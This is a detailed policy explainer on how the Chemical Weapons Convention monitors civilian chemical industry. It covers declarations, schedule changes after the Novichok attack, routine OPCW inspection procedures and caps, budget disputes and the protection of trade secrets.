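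This last entry applies the general purpose criterion to an ordinary company's paperwork. Writing "ink" on a form proves nothing by itself, but it commits the firm to an explanation that an inspector can compare with purchase records and the factory's ink sales.

The National Authority sends all this to The Hague through the OPCW's secure online system, along with the national totals and a breakdown of imports and exports by country. Other States Parties may ask for a list of declared sites. The list would give the ink factory's address, its owner's name and the fact that it handles thiodiglycol, but not the tonnage.

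Suppose the factory does use 12 tonnes in 2026, then loses the contract and goes back to 600 kg. It remains open to inspection until the end of 2029, because the Convention counts each of the previous three calendar years. Without this rule, a plant could handle a large amount in one year and be exempt from inspection the next, when inspectors might still find traces. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the Convention counts only the previous year and the next one.

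A company could lie in its report, and its government could lie for it. Declarations come from the parties the system is supposed to check, so their value depends on what the OPCW can compare them with, such as inspection findings and trade figures.

### Mixtures

The printing company that buys the ink also handles thiodiglycol. If the ink is 10 per cent thiodiglycol and the printer uses 50 tonnes of it a year, the printer is using five tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, well above the one-tonne threshold. Applied literally, the rule would have required printers, and perhaps stationers, to report to an arms control body.

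The Convention generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical from declaration, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical pose a risk to the treaty's aim. The treaty leaves the cutoff for a low concentration to the Conference of the States Parties, which set it at 30 per cent for Schedule 3 chemicals and for the precursors in Part B of Schedule 2. The printer is therefore exempt, but the factory is not, because it starts with the undiluted chemical.

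A fixed percentage is easy for companies to apply, but a smuggler could dilute a precursor to just below it. Testing how easily the precursor can be recovered would be better in principle, though a chemist would have to judge each product. The fixed percentage seems preferable because thousands of small businesses have to understand the rule.

Companies can have trouble working out whether a chemical is on the lists. Some entries name whole families of related molecules, with every combination of certain side groups, so a short list can cover a vast number of substances. The 2024 edition of NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a catalogue that the OPCW compiles and the Indian authority publishes on its website, contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments have declared. A compliance guide on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site (2006) gives firms a five-step method for checking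 a single product. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) now gives governments a flowchart for deciding what counts as a discrete organic chemical.

### When the importer's and exporter's figures disagree

Every international shipment of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical should appear in the national totals of both the exporting and the importing country. If Germany reports that it sent 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Britain and Britain reports receiving 25, the OPCW has a reason to ask both governments about the other 15. A government that wanted to hide an import would therefore need the exporting country to hide it too.

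Two countries' figures for the same trade often disagree even when both report honestly. A shipment that leaves Germany on 29 December and reaches England on 3 January falls in a different reporting year for each country. A solution close to the 30 per cent limit may count as a listed chemical in one country and as an exempt mixture in the other. Britain counts even tiny shipments, so a partner country that ignored them would report a lower total. When goods pass through a third country, the exporter may record the port and the importer the place of manufacture.

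According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Conference has issued guidance to reduce these discrepancies by having governments report imports and exports in the same way. Common rules matter for security because a real diversion is easier to hide among hundreds of clerical errors. Even perfect figures would cover only trade between countries, so they could not show whether a chemical was made and misused within one country.

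### Late and missing declarations

Roughly a quarter of the governments with something to declare miss the main deadline. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 66 States Parties had declared relevant activities by 31 March 2026, the deadline for reporting on 2025, and another six had filed a "nil" declaration to confirm that they had none. The year before, 69 had declared activities and seven had filed nil declarations on time.

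The figures for 2024 give a better idea of the delays, because latecomers have had another year to file. Ninety States Parties eventually declared activities, 21 of them after the deadline, so about 77 per cent were on time. OPCW (2025) had put the share at 83 per cent at the end of May 2025, before seven more late reports came in. For 2023 the on-time share was also 77 per cent, according to OPCW (2025), so there is little sign of improvement or decline.

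Many of the delays are harmless. Belgium filed its 2024 report one day late, Ireland two days late and Singapore four. Indonesia did not file until August, and Turkmenistan not until November. Kuwait sent its 2024 report a year late, on 30 March 2026, at about the same time as it met the deadline for its 2025 report. Iran filed almost four weeks early in 2025 but was not among the countries that met the March 2026 deadline.

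When a government submits its declaration late, the OPCW has to plan inspections in that country from old information, though the delay is not evidence of a weapons programme. In 2007 the Executive Council asked governments to warn the Technical Secretariat when they expected to be late. Only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had done so by the 2026 deadline.

Governments take the forecasts more seriously, or perhaps find them easier because fewer countries have to file them. Of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities, 21 met the October 2025 deadline for declaring their 2026 plans, according to OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). The other three filed within five weeks. For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, only two states with activities to declare filed late, each by a few days.

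Of the 193 States Parties, 101 submitted declarations covering 2024, including nil declarations. Most of the others probably have little or no relevant industry, but some may not know what their firms do because their laws do not require firms to report it. In a July 2025 count of national legislation, OPCW (2025) found that 118 States Parties fully required reporting on Schedule 2 chemicals and 13 partly required it. The numbers were similar for Schedule 3 chemicals and for other chemical production facilities. In the remaining countries, about a third of the membership, a company using ten tonnes of thiodiglycol may have no legal duty to report it.

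### How many sites are on the register

Governments worldwide have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites in recent years. The large majority are "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on the lists. These plants also received 137 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

In 2025 Britain's National Authority passed on declarations from one organisation for Schedule 1 chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. Another 253 organisations supplied data for the national totals because they handled listed chemicals in smaller amounts. The authority deals with about 350 organisations a year.

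The British register was longer in 1998, when 153 organisations reported unlisted organic chemicals and 14 reported Schedule 3 chemicals. The thresholds have not changed, so the most likely explanation is that Britain now makes fewer bulk chemicals. Schedule 2 declarations were steadier, with nine in both 1997 and 2025 and a peak of 19 in between. When chemical production moves to other countries, their governments have to collect the declarations, and they may have much less experience of doing so than Britain has.

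### Adding the Novichok agents

Changing the lists means changing the treaty. A normal amendment requires a special conference at which no State Party votes against it, followed by ratification. Technical changes to the annexes can follow a shorter procedure under Article XV. One or more States Parties propose a change, the head of the OPCW evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no State Party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise the full Conference decides.

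The Conference first changed the schedules on 27 November 2019, more than 22 years after the Convention took effect. An attack in Salisbury, England, prompted the change. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret during the Cold War. Novichoks were not on any of the three lists at the time.

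The attack still violated the Convention, because the general purpose criterion does not depend on the lists. The omission did affect reporting. A government with a laboratory making Novichok agents did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals, count them towards its one-tonne ceiling or notify the OPCW before sending them abroad. It was still allowed to keep only an amount consistent with a permitted purpose, but no routine report would have shown whether it kept more.

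Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed one set of additions, and Russia proposed another. The Conference approved both, adding Novichok agents and a separate group of nerve agents called carbamates. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW formally notified its members and more than two years after the attack.

The Convention provided a way to add chemicals but no timetable for declaring them afterwards. The Technical Secretariat had to work one out from the existing rules, as OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains. The treaty set no deadline for laboratories already making one of the new Schedule 1 chemicals at an undeclared facility, so the Secretariat settled on 2 October 2020, when forecasts for 2021 were due. The first reports on past activity covered only the period from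 7 June to the end of 2020. The Secretariat did not insist on a 180-day pause for declared laboratories that had already begun such work, even if they had changed their facilities to do it.

Changes are rare partly because a proposal needs support from governments that often distrust one another. In 2019, it helped that Russia had also made a proposal. Listing a new agent also means publishing its chemical structure, or that of its family, which can help someone who wants to make it. Each addition creates work for firms and laboratories, and every State Party has to check whether its laws need updating. The breadth of the ban also makes listing less urgent, since a delay affects only what governments must report and what inspectors routinely look for.

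## Routine inspections of civilian plants

The ink factory is open to routine inspection, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, because it forecast 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol for 2026. The procedure is much the same in every country because the Verification Annex sets it out. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by Britain's National Authority (UKNA) for the firms it deals with, describes each step from the company's side.

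### How the OPCW chooses a site

The Technical Secretariat uses algorithms to help choose which sites to inspect. According to UKNA, these take into account how risky a site appears from its declaration and when inspectors last visited, if ever.

The operator of a Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold can expect an initial inspection and then repeat visits. How often inspectors return depends on the chemical, the plant and the work done there. Inspectors have visited British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average, and British Schedule 1 sites every two to three.

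Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities are too numerous for that, so the Annex prescribes a weighted random draw. For example, a dye maker with adaptable equipment might be five times as likely to be selected as a plant that can make only one bulk plastics ingredient, but the plastics plant could still be inspected. UKNA tells firms with Schedule 3 sites or other chemical production facilities that it cannot say how often to expect inspectors.

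The weights for selecting sites include what the Secretariat knows about each site and its activities, and the "equitable geographical distribution" of inspections. For plants making unlisted chemicals, the Annex also lets States Parties propose sites, but the drafters left the basis for these proposals to be agreed later.

The geographical weight has a political purpose. A draw by number of plants alone would send most inspectors to a handful of industrial countries, whose firms would complain that they carried the burden for everyone. Spreading the visits also makes it harder for a government to claim that the OPCW has singled it out. However, inspectors visit some plants partly because of the country they are in, while riskier plants elsewhere go uninspected.

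### Notice and time on site

| Category | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Records inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team reaches the country | No limit | Three previous years and the current year |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | Three previous years and the current year |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year and the current year |
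| Other chemical production facilities | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year and the current year |

The team gets up to 24 hours more to write its report, and the two sides can agree to extend a visit. The treaty allows inspectors to work through the night, but according to UKNA, they try to keep to the plant's normal hours.

Plants that the Convention ranks as less dangerous get more notice and shorter visits. This is convenient for companies, but it conflicts somewhat with the purpose of inspecting flexible plants, because five days' notice is long enough to flush out a reaction vessel and move some drums. Rewriting a year of purchase orders, delivery notes and waste records so that they agree with one another is much harder in that time, which is partly why inspectors rely heavily on records.

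### From the airport to the factory floor

Suppose the OPCW inspects the ink factory in September 2026. The manager should be somewhat prepared, because UKNA makes a preliminary visit to every Schedule 2 site that newly passes the threshold. When the OPCW's notice arrives, an official telephones the factory at once, then confirms in writing the inspectors' names, their arrival time and the focus of the visit. India's procedure is similar. According to NACWC's *Verification*, India's National Authority acknowledges the notice to The Hague within an hour and then informs the plant.

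A team usually has two to four inspectors. They are technically trained, full-time OPCW staff from countries that have joined the Convention, and the British government has accepted each of them beforehand. They land at one of a few designated airports, in this case probably Manchester, where British escorts meet them. The escorts open the inspection mandate, an order signed by the OPCW's Director-General that names the site and the aims of the visit. They also check the inspectors' United Nations passports and compare the equipment, which travels in sealed bags, with a list of approved items. The team must reach the factory within 12 hours of landing. Two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down normally stay with the inspectors throughout.

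The visit begins with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours, though one is usually enough. Declarations do not describe manufacturing processes, so the inspectors arrive knowing very little about how the factory works. The manager explains the history and layout of the site, where the thiodiglycol goes, what other listed chemicals are stored there and which subjects are commercially sensitive.

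The inspectors also get a room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave it to keep the company away from their computers and to keep the company's papers confidential.

After an optional tour, the team proposes an inspection plan and discusses it with the factory and the escorts. It then walks through the parts of the site it has asked to see. These typically include the production plant and its control room, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, disused buildings, the first aid room, the fire station and the security office. Inspectors may ask staff to explain their work. They do not operate equipment, but they can watch employees take samples or measure stock. Inspectors are supposed to have full access, subject to limits that protect confidential information.

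### What the inspectors look for

The most serious thing an inspector could find is a Schedule 1 chemical, such as a nerve agent or mustard gas, especially if the plant is making it. Under the treaty, inspections of plants that produce unlisted organic chemicals have the general aim of checking that the plant's activities match its declaration, and the "particular aim" of checking that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. At Schedule 2 and 3 sites, inspectors also check that nobody has diverted the listed chemical to a forbidden purpose.

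Inspectors cannot prove by visiting a factory that it makes no chemical weapons, so they look for things that secret production would probably require. UKNA gives firms a checklist of what inspectors usually ask about. It covers the number and size of reactors made of stainless steel or of corrosion-resistant materials such as glass linings and nickel alloys. It also covers operating temperatures and pressures, and whether a production line serves one product or several. Other items on the checklist are air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing, the medicines in the first aid room and the nearest hospital.

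These questions make sense because anyone making nerve agent has to keep the workers alive. A plant would need strong ventilation, good filters and medical supplies for poisoning, and few nearby plants would need all three. None of these signs is incriminating on its own. A pesticide maker may have corrosion-resistant reactors, filtered air and a well-stocked first aid room for legitimate reasons. The inspector has to judge whether the equipment fits the products the company says it makes.

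The walk through the ink factory should be quick. The plant blends liquids in open tanks, has no reactors and vents its air through an ordinary fan, so it is very poorly suited to making mustard agent. But someone could still buy thiodiglycol through the factory and send it elsewhere, and inspectors would not discover that by walking through the plant.

### The mass balance

To look for diversion, inspectors compare the amount of a chemical that came in with the amount that left, was used up or remains in store. This is a mass balance:

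opening stock + production + purchases = use + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

The ink factory produces no thiodiglycol and sells none unblended. Suppose it began 2026 with one tonne in its tanks and had bought 9.2 tonnes by the day of the visit. Batch records show that 9 tonnes went into ink, and waste records account for another 0.2. One tonne should therefore be left, and the inspectors can ask to watch staff measure the tanks. If the tanks hold 0.4 tonnes, 0.6 tonnes is missing.

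The discrepancy may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty gauge, a spill or a delivery entered twice. The team would look for one in the invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. It would also have to check whether the ink sales are large enough to explain the 9 tonnes, because a firm that planned to divert thiodiglycol could record batches of ink it never made.

The check is weaker at plants making unlisted chemicals. Inspectors there verify the total amount of organic chemicals produced in the previous year, which the plant declares only as a range. They can confirm, for example, that the total was between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, but they do not trace a particular precursor from the plant gate to the customer. They therefore have to rely more on the physical inspection.

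### Sampling

Inspectors can also take chemical samples, but do so only occasionally and mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Factory staff draw the sample while the inspectors and escorts watch. Two extra inspectors usually come to run the analysis, and they need a laboratory of about 20 square metres on or near the site. If nobody can find a suitable place, samples may go to an OPCW-designated laboratory if the National Authority agrees. A State Party can negotiate the arrangements, but according to UKNA it cannot refuse sampling.

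A clean sample is evidence that a listed chemical was absent when and where staff took the sample, but it doesn't show that the rest of the site is free of it. The instruments may also give false positives, which the team must record on the OPCW's report form, along with how it ruled them out.

Inspectors rarely take samples, which is understandable because sampling is expensive for everyone involved. But it is the only part of the visit that does not depend on the company's records or explanations. A firm has less reason to worry about residues in its pipes if it knows that a routine visit will probably not include sampling.

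### Preliminary findings and the final report

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team writes its preliminary findings. The company and the National Authority read the draft, correct mistakes and point out sensitive information that should not be there. Both sides then sign. Before the inspectors leave, the British escorts check that the team has erased its hard drives and is taking no papers without the company's consent.

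Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the visit with supervisors and may revise the text. The final report normally follows within two weeks. If there are no outstanding points, it goes to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

The OPCW sorts discrepancies into three grades. It labels small errors, such as an outdated company name or the wrong number of plants, "gather further information", and the firm corrects them in its next declaration. These errors are common, particularly on a first visit. More serious discrepancies, such as failure to declare a plant or a production figure that was far off, are graded "issue requiring further attention", and the government may have to resubmit the declaration.

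The most serious grade is "uncertainty". The team records one when it cannot complete a mass balance because records are missing, or when it did not see enough of the site to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical was present. If the ink factory had lost its batch records, the inspectors could record an uncertainty simply because they could not rule out that some thiodiglycol had gone to a weapons maker. UKNA describes such cases as very rare and warns firms that other governments take them as a sign of non-compliance. A British company that failed to keep adequate records or blocked access could also face prosecution.

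This leaves much of the explaining to the company, which is reasonable because only the company has the records. It also gives honest firms a practical reason to keep those records carefully, since muddled records can look falsified.

### The country cap

The Convention limits how many inspections a country has to accept. In any calendar year, the combined number of visits to its Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those categories, or 20, whichever is lower. For a country with *n* declared sites, the cap is:

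min(3 + 0.05*n*, 20)

The two limits are equal when 3 + 0.05*n* = 20, or *n* = 340. Additional factories beyond 340 do not raise the maximum number of visits.

| Declared Schedule 3 and other sites | 3 + 5% of sites | Cap on visits per year | Cap as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,500 | 78 | 20 | 1.3% |

Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards the cap. In Britain, 66 organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals in 2025. If each had one site, the country's cap would be about six. Britain receives around ten inspections a year in total, according to UKNA.

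In the figures that NACWC published for 1997 to June 2024, India never received more than the upper limit of 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and other facilities combined. It reached that limit in 2014 and 2017, each time with one Schedule 3 inspection and 19 inspections of other facilities. Four Schedule 2 inspections brought its total for 2017 to 24.

Governments of countries with large chemical industries had an interest in a cap on inspections, so that they would know the maximum number their firms could face. The cap also stops a few countries from using up the whole inspection budget. But under the formula, the countries with the most factories have the smallest share of them inspected, and these countries presumably also have the most equipment and expertise that a weapons programme could use.

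### What the cap means for deterrence

The percentages in the table are maximum average rates. An individual plant's chance of inspection may be much higher or lower, because selection is weighted. The formula also counts every declared site, including those too small to be inspected. If only 60 of a country's 100 sites are above the inspection threshold, eight inspections cover 13 per cent of the eligible sites.

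Still, the averages give a rough idea of a cheat's chance of being inspected. If selection were purely random, a given plant in a country with 1,500 sites and the full 20 visits a year would have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years. In a country with 100 sites and eight visits a year, the chance would be 57 per cent. With weighted selection, a plant in the larger country with five times the average chance would have roughly even odds of a visit within the decade.

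Inspectors who visit a plant may still miss illicit production. If they would recognise it only half the time, because the plant had stopped the work and cleaned up during its five days' notice, the chance of discovery is half the chance of a visit, or 6 to 7 per cent over ten years for the average plant in the larger country.

That is a weak deterrent at any single plant, but a government planning a weapons programme might need several, and an inspection of any one could expose the others. It would have to keep false records at each plant and rely on the silence of many employees, who may have to answer questions at short notice. A serious finding could also lead another government to request a challenge inspection, for which the site would get only 12 hours' notice. Even a modest risk of being caught may be enough to deter a state from using declared factories if it expects heavy consequences.

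A government could still make a chemical weapons agent in an undeclared building, since routine inspectors visit only the plants that governments have declared. But routine inspections take away the easiest option, which is to make the agent in a working factory that already has the reactors, the chemicals and a plausible reason for having both. Building a separate plant in secret costs more, and intelligence agencies could discover it.

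### 210 visits or 241

The actual number of inspections depends on money and staff. In its November 2025 budget decision, the Conference of the States Parties approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). If no site were inspected twice in the same year, inspectors would visit about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,000 declared sites worldwide in 2026 and just under 5 per cent in 2027.

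The budget for 2026 is about EUR 82.9 million, of which EUR 33.2 million is for verification. That is about EUR 158,000 for each of the 210 visits, but the actual cost per visit is lower because the verification money also pays for other work, such as inspections connected with the destruction of old weapons.

India argued for 241 inspections in both years. In October 2025 it told the Executive Council that the OPCW could afford them without increasing the budget in cash terms, according to the Indian delegation's *Agenda 10(e)*. It pointed out that the Secretariat had carried out 241 inspections a year until recently, and it wanted to respect a decision the Conference had made in 2023. A month later, in the delegation's *Agenda Item 13*, India described 241 as the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic. It suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short in 2027, and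 asked the Secretariat to look for administrative savings.

Indian factories received 25 inspections in 2019, about a tenth of the world total if the OPCW carried out its usual 241. But 16 inspections counted toward India's cap in 2023, so on those numbers it could receive at most four more of this kind. Most of the additional 31 visits would have to go to other countries or to Schedule 1 and 2 sites.

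The figure of 241 inspections is mainly the number the OPCW used before, and nobody in these exchanges seems to have shown that it is the right number for catching or deterring anyone. The argument for restoring it is still sound, because the inspectors' task has not become easier and the number of declared plants has not fallen sharply. The extra 31 inspections would also let the Secretariat include more sites that inspectors have never seen.

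Britain also supported the return to 241 inspections. The Executive Council dealt with the draft 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The following month, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British representative welcomed the 241 inspections and told the Conference that the Council's support had been unanimous. The Conference considered the revised budget at its session of 23 to 27 November. The 2025 decision had already approved 241 inspections for 2027, though that year's funding was still preliminary.

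By then, the more urgent problem was a shortage of cash. Sabrina Dallafior, the Director-General, told the same session that member states had not paid about EUR 20 million of their 2026 contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that she had asked every division to pause operational activities from that date. The United States owed most of the unpaid money, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), and the OPCW had already used up a reserve of EUR 8 million. Dallafior said the activities at risk included training and deployments to Syria. A request to every division would seem to cover factory inspections too, in which case carrying out the approved total of 241 would depend on the money arriving.

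### Listed plants or flexible ones

Governments have also argued for years about which plants inspectors should visit. Other chemical production facilities already get most of the visits, but they are by far the largest group. If, say, 4,000 of the 5,000 declared sites are in this group, the average plant in it would wait 29 years between visits at the 2024 rate of 137 a year, compared with three or four years for a British Schedule 2 site.

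Western governments have generally wanted more visits to the unlisted category. They point to the versatility that led the drafters to cover these plants. A factory with corrosion-resistant reactors and chemists who are used to changing processes could probably start making a warfare agent sooner than the ink factory could. A large phosgene plant that feeds a plastics factory through a pipe is also hard to convert to other uses, so on this view, repeated visits to such plants mostly confirm what inspectors learned last time.

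Many developing countries, particularly in the Non-Aligned Movement, have answered that inspections should follow the schedules' ranking of chemicals by danger. The negotiators listed thiodiglycol because it is close to mustard agent, and that remains true even when it sits in an ink factory that looks harmless. Inspectors still have to check that the chemical has not been diverted, which they can do with a mass balance at a listed site but not by visiting an unlisted plant. The unlisted category is also extremely broad and includes many plants that make one simple product in large amounts and would be of little use to a weapons maker. Countries with a growing number of unlisted plants worry that they will receive more and more inspections for chemicals that the treaty does not name.

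The cap makes the disagreement more acute because Schedule 3 and other facilities share it. In a country that has reached 20 visits, each inspection of a phosgene plant replaces one at a flexible plant. In India, inspections of other facilities rose from two in 2007 to 19 in 2019, while Schedule 3 inspections fell from five to none, according to NACWC.

Schedule 2 visits don't count toward the cap, but they can last four times as long as the visits that do. Cutting one would free time for perhaps two or three short visits, rather than the four that the time limits suggest, because the team also has to travel to each site. The OPCW can save on travel by inspecting two sites in one trip.

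Any additional visits seem better directed at flexible plants, at least once inspectors have seen a Schedule 2 site and found its records in order. But the Secretariat would need to be able to tell which plants are flexible. Declarations for unlisted sites contain so little detail that an algorithm working from them may send inspectors to a plant that could never make a warfare agent. More detailed declarations would make the extra visits more useful, but thousands of firms would have to disclose information they have so far been able to keep private.

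Britain wants the Convention's next Review Conference, in 2028, to reform the verification system substantially. In a November 2026 statement, it said that restoring the number of inspections "cannot be the extent of our ambition", but it did not propose a new way to divide inspections between the categories.

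## Protecting trade secrets and military secrets

Chemical firms wanted short declarations and closely supervised inspections because they worried about what inspectors from rival countries could learn. Governments had a similar worry about their military bases.

### What an inspector might learn

Chemists have published the basic method for making most bulk chemicals, so rival firms often run much the same reaction and compete on the details of the process. These details are expensive to discover. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a new pesticide took about ten years and $25 million to develop and test, and a new drug in the 1980s took about twelve years and $194 million. Patents offered limited protection because a firm had to publish an invention to patent it, and some countries did not enforce patents.

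A trained engineer could learn a lot from ordinary objects in a plant. Drum labels might give a raw material's purity and supplier, and a control panel might show temperatures and pressures. Residue in a valve could reveal another product made on the same line. Company records could show customers, prices and capacity. Small firms had the most to lose, since some depended on a single specialised process.

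Chemical firms already had experience of industrial espionage. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the 11 chemical firms that replied reported attempts to steal confidential information. They counted 21 incidents, six of which cost them $86.25 million in total. But only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed in all industries replied, and victims were probably more likely to do so, so the survey gives little idea of how common theft was.

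### Declaring as little as possible

The treaty protects firms mainly through its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. It limits the OPCW to requiring the minimum information it needs to do its job. American firms had asked to report production in broad ranges, as they now can for Schedule 3 chemicals and unlisted organic chemicals.

A competitor can learn little about a plant's costs or market share from a declared range, but the plant could divert hundreds of tonnes and still be within that range.

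American firms also worried that their own government might disclose their data. Foreigners have the same right as US citizens to request official documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the industry wanted a clearer exemption for its data. Britain made unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under its Chemical Weapons Act a crime, with narrow exceptions.

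### Three levels of secrecy

Information is confidential if the government that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that disclosure could do damage. The policy in OPCW (2017) sets three levels of confidentiality.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a country, a firm or the Convention | Routine correspondence, general reports on verification |
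| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, site photographs, lists of customers |

A government chooses the confidentiality level of its own declarations, and the OPCW cannot lower it without that government's written consent. OPCW staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it.

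Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW routinely gives States Parties one another's declarations, whatever their classification level, so that each can check that the others are complying. Recipients must protect the information, but a firm still has to trust its competitors' governments to do so. Leaving information out of a declaration therefore protects it better than classifying it.

Classification also makes it hard for anyone outside government to check the OPCW's conclusions about a particular plant. The OPCW forbids governments from using secrecy to conceal a violation, but an outside researcher would have no way of knowing if a government did so.

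### Facility agreements

A facility agreement sets the rules for inspecting a particular plant. The OPCW negotiates it with the government, and the plant's owner is closely involved. The Convention requires an agreement for Schedule 2 sites unless the OPCW and the government agree to do without one, and makes it optional for Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities. The agreement covers which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, where staff may take samples and where confidential papers are kept.

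The ink factory's agreement could let inspectors see the weight of thiodiglycol in each batch but not the rest of the recipe. A firm with a secret catalyst could offer samples of its raw material and finished product, but not of the reaction mixture.

The drawback is that a cheater also knows in advance where inspectors will not normally look. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested reducing this problem by letting inspectors take random samples from undeclared vessels connected to declared reactors. Suspicious inspectors may also ask to go beyond the agreement, and a firm that refuses has to satisfy them in some other way.

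### Covered equipment and limited analysis

During a visit, a company may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off computers and put away papers. A piece of tape over a gauge is often enough. Sensitive drawings can stay in a locked cabinet at the plant between visits. This keeps them out of the inspectors' headquarters in The Hague, but an analyst there who later has a question about the pipework may have to wait for the next inspection to see them.

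Covers can also hide a violation. UKNA tells companies to use them sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more requests for information. A company that covers something still has to show that it is complying.

A company may also ask for its samples to be analysed on site, and only for the presence or absence of chemicals covered by the treaty. The inspectors then learn whether a sample contains sarin, for example, but not what else is in it. But a search limited to listed chemicals could have missed a Novichok before these agents were added to Schedule 1 in 2020.

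A plant could also clean its reactors or use them for a closely related product. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that an on-site test might be inconclusive if, for example, a plant made the pesticide methyl parathion in equipment that had made sarin. In such cases, the Convention allows inspectors to send a sample to an outside laboratory with better instruments.

### What inspectors must keep secret

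Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, and the Confidentiality Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after they leave. They also may not record anything they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance. This protects firms, but if something odd that seemed irrelevant later turns out to matter, the inspector will have no notes on it.

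The people best qualified to inspect a chemical plant have usually worked in one, and may want to do so again. In 1993, some analysts proposed barring inspectors from working in private industry for at least five years after they left the OPCW. Others wanted the OPCW to train inspectors from scratch instead of recruiting them from industry. Either proposal would have reduced conflicts of interest, but would probably also have left fewer inspectors able to recognise a suspicious reactor.

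### When a government alleges a leak

If a State Party alleges a breach of confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate. He or she can discipline current staff, bar former staff from working for the OPCW again and, in serious cases, lift a person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

A State Party dissatisfied with the result can take its dispute with the OPCW to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission's 20 members, four from each of five world regions, try mediation first. If that fails, they write a report with recommendations, which are not binding under OPCW rules. The Commission can issue a binding ruling only in a dispute between two governments, and only if both agree to accept it.

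This is weak protection for a company that has lost a valuable process. The company cannot bring a case to the Commission on its own, and the OPCW is not liable under the Confidentiality Annex for breaches by its staff. Theft is also hard to prove. The first sign may be a foreign competitor selling the same product at a price too low to cover the cost of research.

Stronger penalties could make inspections less effective. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a government violating the treaty might try to intimidate honest inspectors by falsely accusing them of spying.

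### More than 200 trial inspections

Governments tested many of these arrangements in real plants while still negotiating the treaty. By 1993, they had carried out more than 200 trial inspections at their own industrial and government sites. The United States had run seven, two of them simulations and five mock inspections.

The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia, which made a chemical that can be converted into nerve agents. Akzo spent about 100 hours and $10,000 on the trial, though industry representatives doubted that these figures were a good guide to the cost of a real inspection by foreigners.

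In March 1990, a team practised an initial visit, a facility agreement and a routine inspection at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore. The company installed a locked container for documents the inspectors would need again. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches, but no confidential drawings.

The third trial, in September 1990, tested a challenge inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to learn as many of its secrets as he could. By looking around and reading records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because he had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. Still, the result suggests that firms had good reason to want close escorts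 and limits on access to records.

The trials helped negotiators refine the inspection procedures. The final treaty includes two measures the Americans tried, locked storage at the plant and negotiated access during a challenge inspection, though it is hard to say how much any one trial contributed to their inclusion.

### Industrial espionage since 1997

After reviewing these risks, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might only marginally increase industrial espionage. A dishonest inspector would need to join the right team, know what to look for and get past the escorts. Bribing or hiring one of the plant's employees would almost certainly be easier. The office also noted that no member country or plant operator had ever complained of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, leaking a trade secret.

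No confirmed case of an OPCW inspector stealing a company's trade secret appears to have become public since 1997. This fits the 1993 forecast but isn't strong evidence for it, since a firm may never discover a theft and the full reports of breach investigations are confidential. Still, the Director-General has to summarise breaches in an annual report to the Conference, so a proven case would be hard to hide from governments.

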